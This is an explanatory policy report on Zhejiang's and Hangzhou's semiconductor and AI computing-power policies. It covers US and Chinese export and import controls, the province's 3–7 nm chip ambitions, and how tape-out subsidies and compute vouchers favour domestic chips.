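# Zhejiang's Semiconductor and AI Chip Policies and the Supply of Computing Power

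## Who makes chip policy in Zhejiang, and what shortage does it address?

Zhejiang is a province on China's east coast, just south of Shanghai. Its capital, Hangzhou, is home to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company. The provincial government supports the design and manufacture of integrated circuits (ICs, or chips) and the supply of computing power to companies that train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Zhejiang Department of Economy and Information Technology ("the department") is involved in both.

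Both policies respond to the same problem. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. More recently the Chinese government has limited purchases of the American chips that Washington allows. A Hangzhou company that needs computing power therefore depends on how many chips Chinese firms can produce, and on decisions in Washington and Beijing that the province does not control.

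### From a chip design to rented computing power

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most companies that sell accelerators don't own a factory. They design the circuits with specialised software (EDA tools), license ready-made circuit designs (IP cores) for the standard parts, and send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. This last step, called tape-out, is expensive and comes before the first sale, and a serious error means paying for it twice. Foundries name their manufacturing generations, or process nodes, in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a denser and usually more efficient chip.

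An accelerator also needs a steady supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. Server makers put several accelerators into one machine. Data-centre operators connect hundreds or thousands of these machines and rent out time on them, so a start-up can train a model without owning a chip. Governments measure total computing power in EFLOPS, each a billion billion calculations per second. Many accelerators perform about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones, so two totals are comparable only if both state the number format.

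China's supply is tightest in the middle of this chain. According to *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, all Chinese AI chip companies depend on the capacity of SMIC, the country's largest foundry, and projected output is a fraction of domestic demand. HBM is a second bottleneck. Chinese memory makers have looked into replacing it with large quantities of DDR5, a cheaper, slower memory they can make domestically. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier of accelerators, competes with Nvidia by networking more chips together, which uses even more foundry capacity.

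When MERICS was writing, the dispute was still over the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and Chinese output has grown since. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic suppliers will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. However, their share can rise without any increase in their output, simply because foreign chips stop arriving.

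A province can do much more for chip design and access to computing power than for advanced manufacturing. It can pay part of a designer's tape-out bill, find land and electricity for a data centre, or use compute vouchers to repay part of what a company spends on renting computing power. CSIS judges that controls on chipmaking equipment have, in the near term, kept Chinese foundries from going beyond 7 nm. Zhejiang's target of 7 to 3 nm chips and equipment, announced in January 2026, starts at that limit.

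### Who decides what

The department's legal duties come from 浙江省人大常委会's *浙江省数字经济促进条例* (2020), the Zhejiang Digital Economy Promotion Regulation. The provincial legislature's standing committee passed it on 24 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021. Under Article 5, the department promotes, coordinates and supervises digital-economy work across the province. Under Article 6, it drafts the provincial digital-economy plan with other departments, submits it to the provincial government for approval and then organises the work. Article 11 gives it the same drafting role for digital infrastructure, which Article 10 defines to include computing facilities.

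Article 8 also makes the department, with the statistics authorities, responsible for the digital economy's indicators, a yearly evaluation and publishing the main figures. Article 4 ties those indicators to the performance reviews of governments from the county level up. The department therefore helps report the results of a plan it writes and advances, which is a reason to look for company accounts and other outside evidence alongside official totals. Article 61 does provide for disciplinary action against officials who falsify the main digital-economy statistics.

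Chips and AI both appear in Article 25, but in different roles. Integrated circuits and "intelligent computing" are on a list of industries that governments must develop. AI is on a separate list of technologies that they should help other industries to adopt. No article requires anyone to build AI on locally designed chips, or to prefer Chinese chips over foreign ones. The legal tools for such a policy were nevertheless already there in 2020:

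- **Investment.** The provincial government sets up a digital-economy fund for major projects (Article 47), and governments from the county level up set aside budget money for digital industries (Article 48).
- **Procurement.** The province may put cloud, big-data and AI products on its central purchasing list. With legal approval, public buyers may skip an open tender for newly developed equipment, products and software (Article 50).
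- **Land and energy.** Governments give the digital economy priority in land, grid connections and energy quotas (Article 53). For a data centre this can matter as much as cash.
- **Vouchers.** Science authorities may issue innovation vouchers that companies spend on research, design and testing (Article 49).

Most of these powers belong to the provincial government as a whole or to other departments. The department plans and coordinates, but it needs the provincial government's approval for its main plans. It also shares responsibility for chip policy with the science authorities and with the local governments that hold much of the land and money.

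In each city, county and urban district, the economy department or another office that the local government chooses has the same duties within its own borders. In Hangzhou, this is the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. Each level draws up a digital-economy plan in line with the provincial one, but Article 11 assigns infrastructure plans to cities and counties but not to urban districts. Spending duties do include urban districts, so a chip designer in a Hangzhou district can end up dealing with three governments, each with its own scheme and budget.

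The central government ranks above them all, sets the national direction and decides what enters the country. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, plans the national computing network, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and telecom industries. Central programmes are also far larger than anything a province can pay for. CSIS estimates that about $150 billion in public money has gone into the chip drive that Beijing began in 2014 and 2015. The drive aimed for domestic producers to supply 70% of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30%.

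### US controls from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American rules. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for exports to China of AI chips above a set performance level and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the accelerator market, designed slower versions to stay under the limit, and BIS changed the limit in October 2023 to cover them. In December 2024 it added HBM and more types of equipment to the controls.

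A Chinese designer might get around both SMIC's limits and the ban on finished chips by having its accelerator made abroad, for instance by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. A further rule, issued in January 2025, closed off most of that route. When an advanced logic chip comes from a designer without "approved" or "authorized" status, the foundry must treat it as a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that BIS narrowed the ways of showing otherwise in November 2026. They now depend on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. This makes SMIC harder to avoid for a designer in Hangzhou.

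Policy on finished chips has been much less steady. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet the US limits. In January 2026 the administration allowed case-by-case licences for the much more powerful H200. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the terms included security conditions, a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States, and ten approved Chinese buyers, including Alibaba.

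Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

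Two days later, the US began to restrict another source of computing power for Chinese companies, which had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China, where the limits on shipments did not apply. BIS (2026) described its new rule as a way to stop companies from using such remote access to get around the restrictions. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies such as Alibaba that have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

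The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centres are counted together. Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned users there.

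The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the next administration had declined to enforce since that May. The November text is an interim final rule. It is in force but open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) still described it as new on 3 December.

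### Beijing's limits and the push to buy Chinese

American rules and Beijing's own import controls both contributed to the shortage in late 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing was approving H200 imports one case at a time. Each buyer's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, and most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne reported that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

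Nvidia rates an H200 at just under one quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second, so the 600,000 in warehouses in Hong Kong could provide about 590 EFLOPS. China's total AI computing capacity in June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). If that total also counts 16-bit calculations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the chips in Hong Kong equal more than a quarter of it. Beijing is accepting a shortage now to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers.

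Demand is meanwhile growing very fast. Daily use of AI models in China rose from about 100 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) in early 2024 to over 500 trillion, according to 华龙网's *4万亿算力网开建 国产算力生态加速成型* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV. The report also mentioned a tenfold gap between supply and demand, but it gave no source or method, so that figure deserves little weight.

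Chinese authorities have pushed companies to buy domestic chips in several ways, few of them public rules. CSIS cites reports that the industry ministry told telecom operators in 2024 to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and that officials have discouraged purchases of American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary". MERICS describes energy subsidies for data centres that use domestic chips, which consume more electricity for the same work. Because of these measures, a provincial grant for using Chinese chips reaches companies that already have other reasons to switch, and it is hard to tell afterwards which reasons led them to do so.

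The most explicit national requirement to use domestic technology is in a draft plan that Beijing has not published. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* summarises a 2026 Bloomberg report that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a nationwide network of data centres, with at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, coming from domestic suppliers. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money. Nine Chinese AI chips, at least one of them from Alibaba, had recently passed a government security review that cleared them for sensitive sectors.

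The NDRC has publicly described something rather different. At its June briefing, spokesman Li Chao said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network (中国网, *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026). On 31 July another spokesman, Jiang Yi, put new direct investment for 2026 to 2030 at 4 trillion yuan. 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, attributes the number to outside institutions and adds that the commission was still working out the detailed plans. By late August CCTV was presenting the estimate as the commission's own.

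The 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan figures cover different spending. Bloomberg's figure excludes private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the NDRC expects companies to make most of the 4 trillion yuan investment. Companies have already started investing. 央视's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), another CCTV report, says Tencent's capital spending rose 176% in the second quarter, to 52.8 billion yuan, and Alibaba's spending on computing rose 75%. The NDRC has warned local governments and companies not to rush in all at once.

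Published accounts of the June and July briefings do not mention an 80% share or any other quota for domestic chips, so as of early December 2026 the requirement is best treated as a reported provision of a draft. At the July briefing, Jiang pointed to the first cluster of 100,000 accelerators built entirely from Chinese technology, now in use, and promised to develop models, chips, cloud services and applications together, according to 金融界's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿* (2026). Local governments know that Beijing wants them to favour Chinese technology, but they have no published national figure for how much of their computing power must be Chinese, or for how Chinese a chip must be to count.

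## How did chips become part of the province's AI plans?

In 2022, Hangzhou's main target for chips was revenue. The city wanted its integrated-circuit industry to grow by 20% a year and reach 80 to 100 billion yuan by the end of 2025, according to *Hangzhou releases measures for integrated circuit industry* (2022), a notice on the city's English website. It also wanted one or two local chip companies with yearly revenue of 10 billion yuan. The city promised up to 50 million yuan for research into key chip materials and core equipment, according to *US-China tech war*, an article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. AI was not among the five technology fields that Hangzhou named as priorities in early 2023.

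### Did Hangzhou reach 80 billion yuan?

Hangzhou probably passed the lower end of its goal two years early, though the evidence is not clear-cut. *“中国芯谷”建设规划方案* (2024), the Hangzhou district of Qiantang's draft plan for a "China Chip Valley", puts the city's chip sales at 93.3 billion yuan in 2023.

The growth this implies is hard to believe, because sales would have had to at least double in two years. An industry growing at 20% a year and on course for 80 billion yuan in 2025 would have had sales of about 39 billion in 2021, and even the 100 billion goal implies only 48 billion.

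The two figures more likely cover different things. Qiantang's total includes materials and equipment as well as chip design, manufacturing and packaging. Across Zhejiang, materials and equipment made up half of the industry's 239 billion yuan in 2023. If the same was true of Hangzhou, its core chip business had sales of about 47 billion yuan that year and needed to grow by 31% a year to reach 80 billion by 2025, the same rate at which the province's core chip sales grew in 2023. Hangzhou's core share is probably higher than half, since the city has over 90% of the province's chip-design business. Confirming the explanation would require a 2025 total that uses the 2022 definition.

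### 2024 and 2025: from chip revenue to chips for models

Local governments began to link chips with AI in 2024. In May, Hangzhou's Binjiang district covered chips and computing power in a single policy, *关于进一步推动集成电路和算力产业高质量发展的若干政策* (2024). The city government's AI measures that July, *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), began with a chapter on computing facilities. A company that won a national or provincial research grant for computing technology could receive another 25% from the city, up to 5 million yuan. The province's draft economic policy for 2025, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）*, called for five clusters of 10,000 accelerators each.

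The Zhejiang Provincial People's Government brought chips fully into its AI policy in May 2025 with *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a document numbered 浙政发〔2025〕10号. Its 27 measures took effect on 31 May 2025 and run until the end of 2027, according to *Zhejiang* (2025), a news summary. The first measure describes the AI industry as a chain that runs from chips and servers through networks, system software and cloud platforms to large models and smart devices.

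Measure 10 introduces chip–model linkage (芯模联动), the programme for developing chips and AI models together. Developers wrote most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so a model that runs well on those may run slowly on a Chinese accelerator, or not at all, until engineers rewrite and tune parts of the code. Chip designers also need to know which calculations the next models will use most. The province proposed a base where model developers and chip designers could do this work together. It encouraged Zhejiang's leading computing companies to adapt their products to both training and inference (running a finished model), to improve their chips, and to get better at connecting 10,000 of them in one cluster.

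The province "advocates" that government departments, computing centres and businesses buy or use Chinese hardware and software, but it sets no quota or penalty. Measure 12, which covers the location and funding of data centres, is much stricter. In principle, nobody may build a large computing centre outside the national hub areas, and local governments and state companies may not invest in small ones. Officials must refuse to register any project that breaks national or provincial siting plans, and the project loses all public support.

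The province gave domestic chips a price advantage. Under measure 15, local governments may use compute vouchers to reimburse up to 30% of a contract for "self-controlled" computing power, but only up to 10% for other computing power. Wenzhou, a city in the south of the province, adopted both rates that August in 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). A company in Wenzhou can therefore still get a subsidy for renting Nvidia chips, but a smaller one than for domestic chips.

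Measure 19 also offered research grants. The province could give up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to a single project on high-performance computing, clusters, training software or chip–model linkage. For major projects led by a provincial research consortium, the province, city and county together could give up to 30 million yuan. Both ceilings had already appeared in the draft economic policy for 2025, where they applied to major science projects of every kind. The measures therefore gave linkage priority within an existing grant system without reserving separate money for it. Ten million yuan can pay for a good deal of software adaptation, but only a small part of the cost of developing an advanced accelerator.

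The department does not lead most of this work. The provincial list names the lead body first after each measure. The provincial Development and Reform Commission leads on chip–model linkage and vouchers, with the department listed second. The science department leads on research grants. The department itself leads on building the industrial cluster and public cloud services, where the target is 100 benchmark cloud companies and 1,000 demonstration uses by 2027.

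Hangzhou followed in June 2025 with a plan for the rest of that year. China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) lists the plan's main targets, including 50 EFLOPS of computing power for AI, a 100 billion yuan AI industry fund and more than 390 billion yuan in core AI revenue.

### RISC-V, storage and AI servers

In *浙江全面推进“两新”深度融合 加快打造全球先进制造业基地* (2025), published in a December special issue of the trade newspaper 中国电子报, the department reported drawing up action plans for smart terminals, the storage industry and RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions. It also reported working to bring AI servers, AI glasses, humanoid robots, large models and software agents to market.

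That account covers the RISC-V plan in only a few characters, with no target, budget or date. RISC-V is attractive because anyone may use it, while a company that designs processors around Arm's instructions needs a licence from Arm, a British company. Hangzhou also has experience with RISC-V, since Alibaba's chip unit T-Head designs processors that use it. But an instruction set only determines which commands a processor can execute, and a company still needs a factory to make the processor. Most of the calculation in an AI server also takes place in accelerators, whose performance depends far more on their design, memory and process node than on the instruction set.

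The department also reported that revenue in the province's chip and AI clusters grew by double digits in the first ten months of 2025. It gave no separate figure for AI chips or servers, so it is hard to tell from this growth whether the push for AI hardware had worked.

### The 2026–2030 outline

The provincial party newspaper, 浙江日报 (2026), printed Zhejiang's general five-year outline on 10 February. The outline has a separate chapter on AI, which mentions chips in two places. Chip–model linkage is now a "major special programme", listed in the paragraph on developing models. Later in the chapter, the province calls for a coordinated chain of chips, large models, agents and application services, and for 1.2 trillion yuan of core AI revenue by 2030.

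The revenue target is the same as the 2030 figure in the province's May 2025 measures, which also set a goal of 1 trillion yuan for 2027. If Zhejiang meets the 2027 goal, revenue will need to grow only about 6% a year to reach the 2030 target. The total also includes models, software and smart devices, so the province could reach it without selling many more chips.

The outline's passage on computing power calls for clusters suited to training domestic large models, but it does not specify who should make the chips. The word "domestic" describes the models, so a cluster of Nvidia H800s, the chips that the Hangzhou company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, would fit the wording. The passage also includes plans for tiered computing services for small companies, universities and hospitals, a single platform to monitor and allocate computing power, and the transfer of less urgent work to data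 centres in western China.

In neighbouring Shanghai, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025) sets a target of 200 EFLOPS of AI computing power by 2027, with more than 70% of it self-controlled. That would be more than 140 EFLOPS if the city meets the overall target exactly. Shanghai doesn't define "self-controlled" or state the number format, so the goal is less precise than it looks. Still, it gives officials a share to report and data-centre operators a reason to be concerned about meeting it. Zhejiang's outline leaves Alibaba and others free to use any chips that the US and Chinese governments allow.

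Chips were more prominent in the five-year plans for industry and the digital economy that provincial officials presented on 27 November 2026. According to 浙江日报's report of the event, *浙江发布“十五五”工业施工图* (2026), the province will build up AI chips, servers and AI cloud services as industries, and speed up work on clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators. The province ranks AI among three digital clusters worth a trillion yuan each, and integrated circuits among supply chains worth hundreds of billions.

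In May 2025 the province had wanted national status for its AI cluster. Zhao Haibin, the head of the department, said at the event that the Hangzhou–Ningbo AI cluster was now one of Zhejiang's 11 national advanced manufacturing clusters, as 邱 (2026) reported in *到2030年数字经济增加值占GDP比重达60% ，浙江“十五五” 谋新篇*. The February outline had set a goal of ten such clusters by 2030, so Zhejiang passed it in the first year.

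### Does the 3–7 nm target still stand?

Zhejiang's most ambitious chip target is rapid progress at nodes from 7 down to 3 nm, set out in a draft industrial plan for 2026 to 2030. *China’s Zhejiang targets 3- to 7-nanometre AI chip breakthroughs* (Chen, January 2026) reported that under the draft the province would focus on chip design and wafer manufacturing. The draft also covered chipmaking equipment, low-power processors, AI chips and RISC-V.

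The 3–7 nm target is best treated as a draft ambition for now, because it is unconfirmed whether the final plan kept it. Neither 浙江日报 nor 邱 mentions it in reporting the November event, but this is only weak evidence that it was dropped, since a press conference on the whole of industry could easily leave out a process node. Other documents from 2026 do not settle the question. The AI chapter of the February outline names no node. The department's May call for proposals for new manufacturing innovation centres, *关于开展“十五五”浙江省制造业创新中心领域布局需求征集工作的通知* (2026), lists fields including chipmaking equipment, photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on chips) and software frameworks for AI computing, but no AI chip and no node. According to a July headline in 每日经济新闻, listed beside its report on Shanghai's industrial plan (2026), the separate "Digital Zhejiang" plan promotes research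 on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

The draft's goal of "rapid progress" is also loose. It covers designing a 5 nm chip, making one, and selling a part to a 7 nm production line in another province. Zhejiang's chances of success differ greatly among the three. A company can design a 5 nm chip in an office in Hangzhou, but making one takes a factory that no Chinese company is known to run at competitive cost.

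### What Zhejiang's factories make

Zhejiang had 28 wafer lines in volume production when Qiantang wrote its draft plan in 2024, 11 of them in Hangzhou and seven in Qiantang itself. A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory processes and cuts into chips. Qiantang says its factories mostly run mature processes on 6- and 8-inch wafers. Manufacturers of advanced processors use 12-inch wafers, but so do many makers of simpler chips, so a factory that uses 12-inch wafers does not necessarily make advanced chips.

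The products are mainly power devices, which switch and control electricity in cars, appliances and solar equipment, and analog chips, which handle signals such as sound or radio waves. The best-known manufacturer, Silan, is among the world's ten largest suppliers of power devices, according to Qiantang's draft. Its 12-inch line in the district could process 10,000 wafers a month. Hangzhou calls itself the "first city of analog chips", but the factories that make these products cannot make a modern AI accelerator.

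Manufacturing is also a small part of the province's chip business. Qiantang's factories earned 5.5 billion yuan in 2023, which the district says was 24% of the provincial total. That puts all of Zhejiang's wafer manufacturing at about 23 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the industry's sales.

The main exception would be Jihai, a 12-inch project in Qiantang. The district wants it to make processors, GPUs and AI chips and to achieve breakthroughs in advanced processes. Jihai was still under construction when the district published the draft, which gives no node for it. The district's wider targets for "China Chip Valley" are about money:

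| Billion yuan | 2023 | 2027 target | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and related industries | 76.1 | 100 | 140 |
| Core chip industry | 8.2 | over 20 | over 30 |
| Total investment in new projects | – | over 30 | over 50 |

Meeting the target in the first row requires growth of 7% a year until 2027. The second requires 25% a year, if the district keeps the same definition, but its chip companies as a whole grew by only 3% in 2023. Qiantang is therefore counting on large new factories, mainly those of Jihai and the power-chip maker Baoding, whose plant was also unfinished. The district admits that limited capacity for treating waste water is another obstacle.

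### Could the province reach 7 nm, or 3 nm?

The first argument for the target is that chip design needs no local factory. However, TSMC is largely closed to Zhejiang's designers, so they must compete for SMIC's 7 nm capacity, and a 3 nm design would have no obvious manufacturer. The most advanced node that Qiantang mentions for a local design company is 12 nm, used in a mobile communications chip from Bibo.

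Zhejiang is stronger in chip equipment and materials, with about 46% of these industries in the Yangtze River Delta in 2023, ahead of Shanghai and Jiangsu. Some of its suppliers say their products are already used in advanced production. 浙江日报's *着力强链补链 平湖打好集成电路产业创新牌* (2026), a report from the small city of Pinghu, describes a vacuum pump by Boya Precision Machinery that the company says is mainly for chip production below 7 nm. The pump is on the province's 2025 list of first-of-their-kind equipment, but the report names no factory that uses it. A pump is also one of the easier parts of an advanced production line. TSMC makes its 3 nm chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Chinese foundries cannot buy these machines.

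A supplier also needs a factory willing to try its products, so Zhejiang's reliance on mature chips is a disadvantage. Qiantang admits that its factories can do little to help test high-end materials and advanced equipment. A Pinghu company that wants to show that a part works at 7 nm has to persuade a foundry outside the province to risk production time on it.

The difference between 7 nm and 3 nm, the two ends of the target, matters for computing power. By Chen's figures, a 7 nm chip has 90 to 100 million transistors per square millimetre, and a 3 nm chip has 200 to 224 million. An accelerator with the same number of transistors therefore needs two to two and a half times as much silicon at 7 nm, so a country short of foundry capacity can make far fewer accelerators from the same number of wafers.

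National policy may help, though it sets no date. In October 2026 the central government called for better advanced-node manufacturing in its new informatisation plan, according to 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划：做精做细芯片成熟制程，提高先进制程制造能力* (2026). It also promoted three-dimensional integration, which stacks chips on top of each other, and designs that calculate inside the memory. Both improve performance without a smaller node. But stacking depends on advanced packaging, and 浙江日报, reporting from Pinghu, calls packaging and testing a prominent bottleneck for the industry. Jiangsu, the province to the north, has more than half of China's packaging business.

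The realistic version of the 2030 target is that Hangzhou companies design accelerators for SMIC's 7 nm lines, and perhaps for a slightly better process, while suppliers elsewhere in Zhejiang sell parts and materials to those lines. To produce 7 nm chips in volume inside the province, Jihai or a similar factory would need both the equipment and the engineers. For 3 nm, Chinese toolmakers would first have to develop substitutes for the lithography machines now used, which no province's subsidies can achieve in four years.

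## How do the subsidies work, and whose chips do they favour?

Hangzhou and its districts subsidise both companies that design chips and companies that rent computing power. Binjiang district's policy covering both took effect on 25 June 2024 and replaced a 2019 policy that covered only chips. The draft had put the local Development and Reform Bureau in charge of the computing measures, but in the final version the Economy and Information Technology Bureau leads on both chip design and computing power.

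### Help for chip designers

Binjiang repays part of what a chip designer spends before it has a chip to sell, and later part of what the first customers pay. The rates are maximums, so officials may pay less.

| What the district helps to pay for | Maximum share | Cap per company (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying EDA tools | 20% | 1 |
| Buying EDA tools from companies that help set up an official "sign-off centre" | 50% | 2.5 |
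| Buying IP cores | 20% | 2 |
| First tape-out below 10 million yuan | 30% | 3 |
| First tape-out from 10 million yuan | 15% | 20 |
| Buying newly launched chips | 30% | 1.5 |
| Developing EDA tools | 15% | 20 |
| Developing chipmaking equipment or materials | 15% | 50 |

The tape-out subsidy drops sharply once a tape-out costs 10 million yuan. A designer whose first tape-out costs 9.9 million can claim up to 2.97 million, but one whose first tape-out costs 10 million can claim only 1.5 million. The maximum subsidy doesn't return to 2.97 million until the cost reaches 19.8 million. The subsidy is capped once the cost reaches about 133 million, so a company with a 200 million yuan tape-out can recover at most 10% of it.

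Designers of simple chips therefore get the highest rate. Tape-out costs rise steeply at smaller process nodes, so the designer of an advanced AI accelerator will usually recover a smaller share of that cost than the designer of a power chip, though a larger sum. The subsidy covers only the first tape-out, so if a serious error forces a second, the designer gets nothing more under this rule, and a young company may have little money left by then.

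Any "key chip product" in a priority field can qualify for Binjiang's tape-out subsidy, whether or not it is for AI. The policy doesn't list the priority fields, and it doesn't require designers to use a Chinese foundry.

The district's preference is much clearer in design software. A designer gets the 50% subsidy rate for tools from companies that help set up a provincial or national centre for sign-off, the last round of software checks before tape-out. Below the caps, such a tool can cost 60% more than another and the designer still pays the same after the subsidy. The draft had offered 50% for tools developed by local companies, but under the final wording a supplier from another province could also qualify.

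A new chip also needs a first customer willing to build an unproven part into its products. Device makers and system integrators can recover up to 30% of what they spend on newly launched chips if they have no ownership ties to the chip company and buy at least 3 million yuan's worth in a year. For chipmaking equipment and materials, the rate is only 2%, or 100,000 yuan for every 5 million spent. Zhejiang's equipment suppliers struggle to find factories that will try their products, and a 2% subsidy does little to offset the risk to a production line.

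### What a voucher does to the price of Chinese compute

Vouchers are the main subsidy for customers of computing power. Hangzhou's July 2024 measures raised the total value of its vouchers to 250 million yuan a year, with the scheme to run until the end of 2027. A company can recover up to 30% of the cost of a contract for training or running models on domestic computing facilities, and generally up to 20% on other facilities. It must rent from a data centre that fits the city's plans or from a partner in the city's scheme for matching buyers with suppliers.

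In Hangzhou, a company renting Nvidia chips for 10 million yuan would pay 8 million after a 20% subsidy. It would also pay 8 million for a domestic contract priced at 11.43 million, because the subsidy is then 30%. Domestic compute can therefore cost about 14% more before subsidies and still match on net price. In general, the break-even price ratio is the share that the customer pays for other compute divided by the share it pays for domestic compute, which in Hangzhou is 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14.

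With the 30% and 10% rates in Wenzhou's 2025 policy, the margin rises to about 29%.

| Scheme | Domestic compute | Other compute | How much more domestic compute can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, 2024 | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Hangzhou, services built on registered foundation models | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Wenzhou, 2025 | 30% | 10% | 29% |
| Hangzhou draft, April 2025, with national vouchers | 45% | 25% | 36% |

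These margins apply to the price of a finished job, which also depends on the chip's speed. If a Chinese chip takes one and a half times as long as an Nvidia chip to train the same model, its hourly price must be about 24% lower for the Hangzhou customer to break even. The customer may also have to pay engineers to adapt its software, and the voucher doesn't cover that cost.

The caps weaken the preference for Chinese chips among the largest users. Hangzhou normally pays a company no more than 8 million yuan a year, a limit it reaches with 26.7 million yuan of contracts that use Chinese chips or 40 million of other contracts. Above 40 million, the company gets 8 million either way, so the subsidy gives it no reason to choose Chinese chips. The city may raise the cap for companies that develop multimodal foundation models (large general-purpose models that handle images or sound as well as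 text), but it doesn't say by how much. Wenzhou's cap is only 500,000 yuan, so its larger margin in favour of Chinese chips disappears once a customer spends 5 million.

Hangzhou also makes an exception to the lower rate. A company that builds agents or other services on a registered multimodal foundation model (one filed with Chinese regulators, as public generative AI models must be) can get up to 30% whichever chips it uses. A start-up running such a service on Nvidia hardware can therefore get the same rate as one that rents Chinese accelerators. Wenzhou's separate "model vouchers" similarly repay up to 30% of the cost of using another company's model, with no condition about the hardware.

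Neither city defines domestic or self-controlled compute, so it is unclear whether an accelerator designed in Hangzhou and made by TSMC, or a Chinese accelerator with Korean memory, would count.

### Are the 2024 rates still in force?

Hangzhou planned to repeal and replace its 2024 measures within a year. Its draft plan of April 2025, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）*, would have kept the 250 million yuan a year and the city's 30% and 20% rates, but let customers combine city vouchers with a national scheme. Customers using both could have recovered 45% of a domestic contract and 25% of any other.

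The city released the final plan on 4 June 2025. *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025), an announcement on a city news site, describes a four-year voucher programme worth 1 billion yuan, which matches 250 million a year. It also mentions "comprehensive subsidies" of 60%, well above the draft's 45%. The announcement gives no separate rates for domestic and other compute, and it is unconfirmed whether the final plan repealed the 2024 measures as the draft proposed. The 14% margin is therefore certain only under the 2024 rules. The preference for Chinese chips has gone if every customer can now get 60%, but it may be much larger if only users of domestic compute can.

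### Huawei in 2024, Alibaba in 2026

A voucher for domestic compute treats all Chinese chips alike, but Binjiang's 2024 policy favours Huawei's technology by name. The district promised to build an innovation centre for Ascend, Huawei's AI accelerators, and an adaptation centre for Kunpeng, its general-purpose server processors. The policy also supports testing, software conversion and training for MindSpore, Huawei's framework for programming AI models, and for two operating systems that Huawei started. It mentions no chip from Alibaba or any other Zhejiang designer.

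Binjiang's compute subsidy has also supported Huawei. The district pays up to 50% of a contract with the Hangzhou AI computing centre, a public facility in Binjiang, to a maximum of 1 million yuan a year. The centre opened in May 2022 with Huawei's Atlas 900 cluster, according to 钱's *杭州人工智能计算中心上线* (2022), a China News Service report. Huawei's product page, *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)*, describes that cluster as thousands of Ascend 910 processors, so at least the original chips were Huawei's. The centre's 2023 user guide includes an introduction to Ascend among its opening chapters. Huawei is based in Shenzhen, Guangdong, so the subsidy supported a Chinese supplier from outside Zhejiang.

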